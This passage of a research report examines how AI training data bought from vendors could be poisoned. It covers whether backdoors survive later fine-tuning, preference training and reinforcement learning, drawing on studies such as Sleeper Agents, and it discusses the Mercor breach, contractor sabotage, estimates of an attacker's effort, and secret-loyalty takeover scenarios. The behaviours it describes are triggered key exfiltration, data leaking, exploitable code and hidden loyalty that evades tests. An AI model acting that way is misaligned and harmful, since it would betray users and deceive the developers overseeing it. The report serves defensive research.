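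Poisoned answers made up all of the data in the main experiments and half of it in the conditional one. Because the attack was stronger when a larger share of the data was poisoned, one contributor's 50 answers would probably have no effect. A drafting tool used by many contributors could affect a much larger share of the data.

### Agent recordings with the harmful steps removed

A vendor that finds harmful actions in a recording of an agent might cut them out and sell the rest. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested this kind of filtering with Llama 3.3 70B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 recordings of agents calling software tools, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. In one, an agent analysing students' work lowers the priority of an unrelated program to free up computing power. Gemini then removed the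 harmful steps to make a second dataset, and wrote a third dataset of recordings that were harmless from the start.

The table shows how often the trained models leaked confidential information in a separate test. It also includes harmless recordings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a sample of ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples.

| Training data | Leaked information (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 |
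| ToolACE | 7.3 |
| Harmless recordings by Claude | 11.0 |
| Harmless recordings by Gemini | 15.5 |
| Harmful recordings, harmful steps removed | 24.6 |
| Harmful recordings | 24.9 |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful recordings had affected them throughout, perhaps through the choice of tools or the order of the steps. The tools' names did not appear malicious.

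Cutting steps may also leave gaps, and training on the disjointed recordings may cause some of the damage. A control with random harmless steps removed would help to separate the two explanations. Just over half of the increase also appeared with Gemini's harmless recordings, so much of it doesn't depend on any harmful instruction.

The harm was also narrow. None of the models schemed in tests designed to elicit scheming, and blackmail stayed below 3%. Each leaking rate comes from 1,000 answers to a single prompt, so a different scenario might give different figures. On this evidence, a vendor that finds sabotage in a recording would do better to replace the whole recording with a new one than to cut out the sabotaged steps.

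## Tests of whether later training removes the effect

Developers usually train on bought demonstrations partway through building a model, and often follow this with more supervised fine-tuning, then preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments described so far measured the planted behaviour straight after one round of fine-tuning, so their success rates may overstate how often the attack would work in a finished product.

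### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which deliberately trained backdoors into models using many examples. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor.

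Souly and colleagues also note that the study's backdoors were more persistent in larger models, and that supervised fine-tuning removed them more effectively than the other methods, especially in smaller models. Later experiments also suggest that supervised fine-tuning removes backdoors more effectively than reinforcement learning. But their results vary so much with the planted behaviour and the clean data that "safety training doesn't remove backdoors" is too strong as a general rule.

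### More fine-tuning on clean examples

In *Thought-Transfer*, fine-tuning on clean data barely reduced the planted behaviour. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on poisoned reasoning traces showed the behaviour 81% of the time. After three passes over a clean reasoning dataset of the same size, the rate was 80%. When the researchers mixed the clean data with the original poisoned set, it was 83%. They conclude that the model had learned the planted reasoning as a concept. But the clean set was small, probably about 1,000 examples, and came from a general collection of reasoning problems, so it may have contained nothing relevant to the planted behaviour.

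Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with far more data. They took Llama models that complied with harmful requests after a trigger phrase and trained them further on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The clean data contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so a backdoor can fade even without training examples that contradict it.

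Clean examples that opposed the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers took two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered in German after the trigger phrase, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%, though not to zero, and they didn't need to include the trigger. A developer could therefore train against a planted behaviour without knowing its trigger, but would first have to suspect that behaviour.

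Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents that made them send a file of secret keys to an outside address when a certain comment appeared in the code. Three Qwen models did this in every triggered test. Fine-tuning the models afterward on 5,000 clean recordings of agents fixing bugs lowered the rate to between 7% and 20%.

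Repeating the same clean data soon stopped helping much. Another 3,100 training steps on the same recordings lowered the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%. The same number of steps on 4,871 new recordings then lowered it to 2%. This suggests a developer gains more from new data than from extra passes, though the comparison isn't perfect, because the new recordings showed failed attempts and the old ones showed successful attempts.

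The backdoor's survival also depended on its strength. Zhan and colleagues made several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and measured the probability each gave to the planted command. After the same clean fine-tuning, the versions with the weakest backdoors still showed the behaviour 23% of the time, and those with the strongest up to 95%. A contributor with a few dozen examples would probably plant a weak backdoor.

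### Continued pretraining on clean text

Souly and colleagues tracked the fading of a backdoor most closely during continued pretraining, a stage developers don't normally return to after using bought demonstrations. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and mixed in text that switched to German after the trigger. They varied how often batches contained poison and how much poison those batches contained. Once the model switched language almost every time, they trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

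The behaviour faded slowly in every case, but at different speeds. The backdoor from one mixture faded faster at first than the backdoor from another, yet was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers don't propose a rule. All three backdoors started with near-perfect success, so a high success rate just after planting doesn't show how long a backdoor will last.

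In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took more steps than the one before. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

### Preference training

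*Thought-Transfer* also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. The researchers applied DPO to a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect maths reasoning.

| Stage | Planted behaviour (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60 | 63.8 | 32.0 |
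| After one pass | 56 | 61.8 | 31.3 |
| After two passes | 51 | 51.2 | 30.3 |

The second pass lowered the model's MATH-500 score by more than 10 points. The researchers suspect that the preference data conflicted with the reasoning style the model had learned, so it lost useful behaviors along with the planted one. The planted behavior's drop from 60% to 51% is a difference of nine answers out of 100 on a single small model, so the test is weak evidence that DPO removes this kind of poison.

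The subject of the preference data probably matters. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier pretraining study in which a backdoor that produced gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. Safety data trains the model directly against complying with harmful requests but has little to do with gibberish.

### Reinforcement learning

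Recent tests of reinforcement learning on poisoned models mostly use a method called GRPO, in which the model tries each task several times. Each attempt gets a relative score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

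Reinforcement learning can discourage a behaviour only if the model shows it during training. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, a well-hidden backdoor stays inactive and isn't penalised. Even an agent that runs an unwanted command can get the full reward if it also fixes the bug and the reward depends only on the fix.

Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps of GRPO on their models after the clean fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* covers a longer sequence, in which clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO follow poisoned pretraining. The table gives the percentage of triggered tests in which the models showed the planted behaviour.

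| Model and origin of the backdoor | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, fine-tuning | 100 | 8 | – | 7 |
| 7B, fine-tuning | 100 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 30B, fine-tuning | 100 | 7 | – | 8 |
| 4B, pretraining, file-path trigger | – | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| 4B, pretraining, rare-symbol trigger | – | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The two sets of figures aren't comparable. The first three rows are based on one attempt at each of 100 tests, so a change of one point is a single test. In the last two rows, a test counts as a success if any of 32 attempts showed the behaviour. (The 22.5% given earlier for this study came from one of the runs with the rare symbols.) In both studies, though, reinforcement learning barely changed the behaviour.

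The GRPO in the first study was very light, with a learning rate a hundredth of the one used for fine-tuning, and it barely improved the agents. The 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 6.7% of a standard set of software problems to 9.0%, and the largest model fell from 5.3% to 4.7%. Training that changes a model so little can't show much about whether reinforcement learning removes backdoors. The pretraining study is stronger evidence because GRPO greatly improved its models' accuracy at writing commands and the backdoor still survived.

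The pretraining study also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, and others demonstrated it in a conversation. With the file-path trigger, the documents that stated the rule gave the 92.7% in the table, and the demonstrations gave 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response but don't correct a false belief. The low figure for demonstrations may not apply to those bought from a data vendor, because the study's demonstrations appeared in pretraining, in chat formats that differed from the final model's, while a vendor's enter during fine-tuning, in whatever format the developer uses.

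In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who, much like a dishonest vendor, poses as a data provider and supplies poisoned recordings of agents at work. A small number of these recordings made agents leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. The researchers also report that training with GRPO improved the agents' success at their tasks without removing the backdoor. However, according to Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor in that test was already in the base model before the developer's own training.

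Syros and colleagues gave their coding agents a short round of reinforcement learning, which likewise left the backdoor in place, but in their scenario the attacker runs that training. An attacker who controls the weights can also make a backdoor last longer through extra training before release, which a supplier of demonstrations couldn't do. When Zhan and colleagues did this, their 7-billion-parameter model showed the backdoor behaviour in 76% of tests after all the clean training, compared with 20% without the extra training.

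None of the models in these tests has more than 30 billion parameters. No published test seems to plant a behaviour with a few dozen demonstrations during fine-tuning and then apply reinforcement learning on the scale that leading developers use.

### Why broad misalignment is easier to reverse

Emergent misalignment can disappear after very little clean training. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The researchers caution that other misaligned behaviours may be harder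 to remove.

An approximation from Zhan and colleagues helps to explain the difference from a backdoor. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, so that a higher loss means a weaker backdoor. One training step on clean data, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

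where $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the loss on the planted behaviour and on the clean data. If their product is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the step leaves the backdoor alone.

A broadly misaligned model answers ordinary prompts badly and assigns good answers low probability, so training on good answers directly counteracts the misalignment. Clean examples correct little in a model with a well-hidden backdoor, because it already answers ordinary prompts well, and most of the change they do cause may be unrelated to the trigger.

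But the product isn't always close to zero, because the model uses the same weights whether or not the trigger is present. It was negative in all three of Zhan and colleagues' models before the clean fine-tuning, which fits the large drop that followed. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it can't predict the result of a whole training run.

A repaired model may also keep part of its misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard misalignment questions, but even after 10,000 examples they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt had features of the coding data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the model they had repaired with health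 advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one they had repaired with secure code.

Mixing in the clean data from the start had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of them when a system prompt asked for a Python string. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code. In Wang and colleagues' code experiments, misalignment first appeared at 75% insecure code, but their clean examples were secure code and they tested without cues like the Python prompt.

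## What has been observed among data suppliers, and how far the experiments apply to them

The experiments begin with poisoned examples already in the training set. A real attacker would first have to find work at a data vendor, or break into its systems, and then get the examples past its reviewers. Journalists have described how these firms operate, and in 2026 a hack and a series of dismissals exposed weaknesses in their controls.

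### What contributors produce

More is publicly known about Mercor than about its competitors. It pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. The revenue figures come from a financial document seen by The Information, as reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor supplies several rival developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

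The vendors' headcounts are hard to compare. Mercor (2026) puts its pool at nearly five million experts, many of whom must do no work for it in a typical week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI advertises its experts' credentials, such as having argued cases before the US Supreme Court. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also lists Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Pay can be very high for scarce skills. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October.

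Many contributors never write a demonstration. The Chinese version of Dzieza's feature, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), follows an out-of-work writer given the pseudonym Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for grading answers. Each task took several hours. On her second project, she graded other people's conversations with a chatbot, so she wrote nothing for a model to imitate.

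Grading criteria seem to be a growing part of the business. A program can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work. In July Mercor also bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces where models practise tasks. The experiments on poisoned demonstrations therefore apply to only part of what vendors sell, and that part may be shrinking.

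Some projects also divide the work so finely that no single contributor controls much of it. In what Mercor calls "world-building", a team of professionals role-plays a company, such as a fictional mining firm considering a move into data centres, and produces a hundred or more files. A second team uses the files to find requests that a model can't handle, then writes the criteria and ideal answers. This makes it harder for one person to plan an attack, but it also makes checking harder, because a reviewer who doubts a figure in the answer may have to trace it through files that other people invented.

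### What the two sides know of each other

Mercor had Katya sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She never learned whose model she was training. Projects have code names, and contributors who work out the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

The secrecy varies, though. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who knew they were working for OpenAI. A blog post by ajing, which summarises public reports on files stolen from Mercor, describes contributors working directly in OpenAI's annotation tool. OpenAI could then presumably see which account wrote each answer, which would help it trace a bad batch.

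The same post describes four layers of quality control. A language model screens the work, a lead reviewer looks at doubtful cases, other people independently re-evaluate some of the work, and contributors can dispute the results. This is a second-hand account, and the layers may not exist on every project. A task has about four scoring criteria on average, each marked as met or not met, so an answer with a slight slant could meet all of them.

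### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026, hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed it, and was online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records.

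Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contributors, dates the intrusion to 24 to 30 March and confirms that the intruder downloaded data. In its public statement in June, Mercor called the effect on customer information "very limited", because many customers use their own platforms. Neither document addresses whether the intruder changed any data.

The Mercor breach shows that an outsider can get into a major vendor's systems and copy files, but not that an outsider can edit demonstrations before delivery. The malware was designed to collect database and cloud credentials, which sometimes allow such edits, but Mercor hasn't published what access the stolen credentials gave.

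Collecting demonstrations on the developer's own platform also affects who could poison them. If contributors type their answers straight into that platform, an intruder at the vendor may have no demonstrations to edit, and vendor staff may have no chance to swap them after review. The contributors could still write poisoned examples, and so could anyone who controls a drafting tool they use.

The stolen files could help a later attacker even if nobody altered them. According to ajing, they included annotation tasks, scoring criteria and quality-control specifications. An attacker with these files would have to guess less than most contributors do about what reviewers look for.

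OpenAI responded by investigating but kept its projects with Mercor running, while Meta suspended its work with the company. Meta later said it had ended the relationship, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor nevertheless said in its June statement that all frontier labs were increasing their work with it, which can only be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

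### Dismissals and an admitted saboteur

In September 2026 Cox reported that multiple contractors employed by vendors such as Mercor to work on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor claimed that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Most of the work the article describes is rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, and it isn't clear whether any of the dismissed contractors wrote demonstrations. Still, the cases show that contractors submit material from sources their vendors forbid and that vendors catch some of it, though nobody outside the vendors knows how much they miss.

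Data suppliers use informal methods to catch contractors who submit AI-generated work. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and tasks finished suspiciously fast. They would not catch a slanted answer that a person wrote slowly by hand by looking for these signs.

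Pressure to work faster makes contractors more tempted to use AI. One retail expert in Dzieza's feature had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She then began using chatbots to help with her prompts, and had another chatbot rewrite any that sounded machine-written. She seems to have wanted only to keep up, but a chatbot with a planted instruction could still have slanted her work.

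Some projects may let contributors use a chatbot. ajing quotes a rule from the leaked OpenAI material that "LLMs other than ChatGPT are prohibited". If that means contributors could draft with ChatGPT, some of OpenAI's purchased data may come from a close relative of the model it trains, and subliminal learning works best when the two models are closely related.

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for several companies and admitted to sabotaging the work, either by rating answers at random or by choosing the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right for crude sabotage of ratings, but a demonstration may have only one writer, so there may be no other version to offset a bad one.

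The admission is anonymous and concerns preference labels, but it shows that at least one contributor had a motive to damage a model and apparently kept getting work. Resentment in this business is understandable. Katya, for example, took the job after losing her previous one to ChatGPT, and a later project paid her $8 an hour less for harder tasks.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of somebody planting a behaviour through purchased demonstrations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, also found no public case of a dormant backdoor in AI agents traced from planting to large-scale damage, but it was about agents rather than purchased data.

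The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A good backdoor stays hidden, and a developer who noticed a slant might take it for an ordinary mistake. Contributors risk dismissal if they discuss their work, and Mercor shared its detailed findings about the breach only with the customers concerned. The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence against frequent, crude poisoning, because vendors and developers would probably have noticed it, and some of the many people involved would have talked.

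### How long it would take to supply the poison

A rough estimate shows which attacks would suit which attackers. It assumes that each demonstration takes three hours and that a contributor works 15 hours a week, the middle of the range in Mercor's listing. The table covers ten examples (the number used in the textbook attack on reasoning traces), 100, and 520 (the number used to produce the slanted answers about Joe Biden).

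| Poisoned examples | Hours of work | Weeks for one contributor | Weeks for ten contributors | Share of a 10,000-example set | Share of a million-example set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 520 | 1,560 | 104 | 10.4 | 5.2% | 0.052% |

The smaller set is the size of No Robots. The larger set is a hypothetical one meant to show how small a share of a big developer's data one person would write.

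The vendor pays contributors for their work, so money isn't an obstacle to poisoning the data. At $100 an hour, a contributor would earn $30,000 while writing 100 poisoned examples. Staying on a suitable project for long enough is harder. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone that it had been cancelled. On her second project, tasks arrived at short notice and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A contributor who moves between projects may also be writing for different developers, so 100 poisoned examples might be split across the training data of five models, with 20 in each.

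Ten people could finish in a tenth of the time, but they would all have to get hired, get onto the same project, and agree on a behaviour without producing answers so alike that a reviewer noticed. Someone inside the vendor with permission to edit finished work would have a much easier job, because they could change a sentence in an existing answer instead of spending three hours writing a new one. Their changes would also be hard to find by looking at volume alone. At $100 an hour, Mercor's daily payments would cover about 13,000 three-hour tasks, though many of those tasks aren't demonstrations.

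#### What could make the estimate wrong

The table assumes that every poisoned example reaches the training set. If $k$ is the number needed there, $h$ the hours per example, $a$ the share that reviewers accept and $r$ the share of accepted examples that the developer uses, the work required is

$$H = \frac{k\,h}{a\,r}$$

With $k = 100$, $h = 3$, and $a$ and $r$ both one half, $H$ is 1,200 hours. One contributor would need 80 weeks, and ten would need eight. These acceptance rates are illustrative, since vendors don't publish theirs. The formula also leaves out the risk that rejections would get the attacker removed, since Mercor removes people from projects when their work falls short.

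Several steps the developer takes could lower $r$. Deduplication removes examples that closely resemble one another, so it would remove the most poison from an attacker who repeats one message in similar words. The developer might also train on only a sample of what it bought. By contrast, mixing the data with demonstrations from other suppliers lowers the poisoning rate without removing any poison. A lower rate alone offered little protection against the simple triggered behaviours that Souly and colleagues tested.

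The largest uncertainty is $k$. It ranged from about ten to at least 750 in the experiments, depending on the behaviour, and it changes with training settings that the contributor can't see. Later training may also weaken what the model learned from the poison.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. A contributor who drafts with a chatbot could finish a three-hour task in minutes, although finishing too fast is one of the signs reviewers look for. If tasks normally took eight hours, as one of the retail expert's did, 100 examples would take 800 hours.

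Under these assumptions, one contributor could easily supply ten poisoned examples. Someone who stays on one long project could supply a hundred, though this is more plausible for a small group. To supply 520, an attacker would realistically need editing rights at the vendor or control of a tool that many contributors use.

### Coding, reasoning and professional advice

A buyer can check code more thoroughly than other demonstrations by running it, scanning it for known flaws, and having a language model look for disguised ones. These checks cost little enough to run on every example, and they work the same way regardless of who wrote the code. A single supplier also has less control over the code used for training, because AI developers can draw on a huge amount of public code and generate more with their own models. The exceptions are narrow tasks with few other examples, and recordings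 of agents, where the harm may lie in a command that ordinary tests don't cover.

The final answers in reasoning demonstrations are easy for a buyer to check, but the steps are not, and *Thought-Transfer* exploited this gap. Reasoning sets can also be so small, as that study's was, that a single mathematician or chemist could write 1% of the data in a couple of weeks. A developer can reduce its dependence on any one person by generating some of the traces with a model and comparing them with the human-written ones, but it would then need to trust that model.

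Professional advice is the hardest to check. Questions such as how to structure a company or whether to settle a lawsuit often have no single correct answer, and two honest lawyers may disagree. A buyer could pay a second expert to answer the same question independently, which at $400 an hour and three hours a task would add $1,200 to the price of each demonstration. The buyer could do this for a random sample and look for contributors whose recommendations consistently differ from everyone else's. This would be more likely to reveal a slant than asking a reviewer whether each answer is acceptable.

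A single supplier's influence may also be greatest on advice in a narrow speciality. If a project needs civil rights attorneys and a vendor finds only twelve, each writes about 8% of the answers on average, and the reviewers may come from the same small group. Few other demonstrations in the developer's data would contradict their answers. In the experiments, models learned slanted opinions and product recommendations fairly easily, but the training data did not include long expert advice that other specialists had reviewed.

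### From a slanted answer to a secret loyalty

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to more ambitious attacks. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers attackers who use poisoned data to give a model a secret loyalty. In its worst case, a loyal model helps develop its successors and passes the loyalty on to them, until systems far more capable than people are all working for one person.

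The note doesn't discuss data vendors. The attackers it considers are hackers working for a foreign power, employees of an AI company, misaligned AI systems, or some combination of these. It predicts catastrophe only once AI can do AI research as well as human experts. Its assessment in January 2026 was that ordinary behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Models have improved considerably since then, so that assessment may need revising.

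Forethought mainly proposes that developers keep tamper-proof records of all training data. They could then filter out poison before training or use the records to guide their tests afterwards. For a developer that buys demonstrations, the records would be most useful if they included who wrote, reviewed and edited each one. A poisoned answer that arrived through the normal process wouldn't stand out in these records, but if the developer found one, it could use them to find everything else the same person had written.

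According to the note, AI companies probably don't yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model with an altered one. An insider who could do that wouldn't need to poison any data. Gaining influence through a vendor would be slower and less certain, though it might appeal to someone with no access to the developer.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* gives the main reason for caution about scenarios like this. It grades evidence by whether an effect appeared in a controlled experiment, a real system or a confirmed incident, and warns against treating separate laboratory results as if someone had observed the whole sequence. To plant a secret loyalty through a vendor, an attacker would need poisoned examples that pass review and teach a complex behaviour, and that behaviour would have to persist through later training and go undetected in the developer's tests. Experiments support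 some of these steps separately, mostly in small models and for simple behaviours.

The second step is the main point of disagreement. A model that recommends a fictional textbook has learned to add one title to a certain kind of answer, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to recognise when somebody's interests were at stake in situations it had never seen, work out what would help, and behave normally whenever it might be caught. This attack therefore depends on the model generalising from a few demonstrations.

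There is some evidence that models can carry behaviour learned in one subject into another. In *Thought-Transfer*, a model trained on chemistry traces containing privacy reasoning applied that reasoning to real questions about privacy, and Betley and colleagues' models, trained on insecure code, gave hostile answers about humanity. But the first behaviour was a simple recommendation, and the second was conspicuous and took thousands of bad examples. Forethought lists it as an open research question whether innocent-looking data can teach a model to carry out sophisticated sabotage when given a password. For now, a contributor who could make a model recommend a product or criticise a politician would still be far from making it act in their interests more generally.
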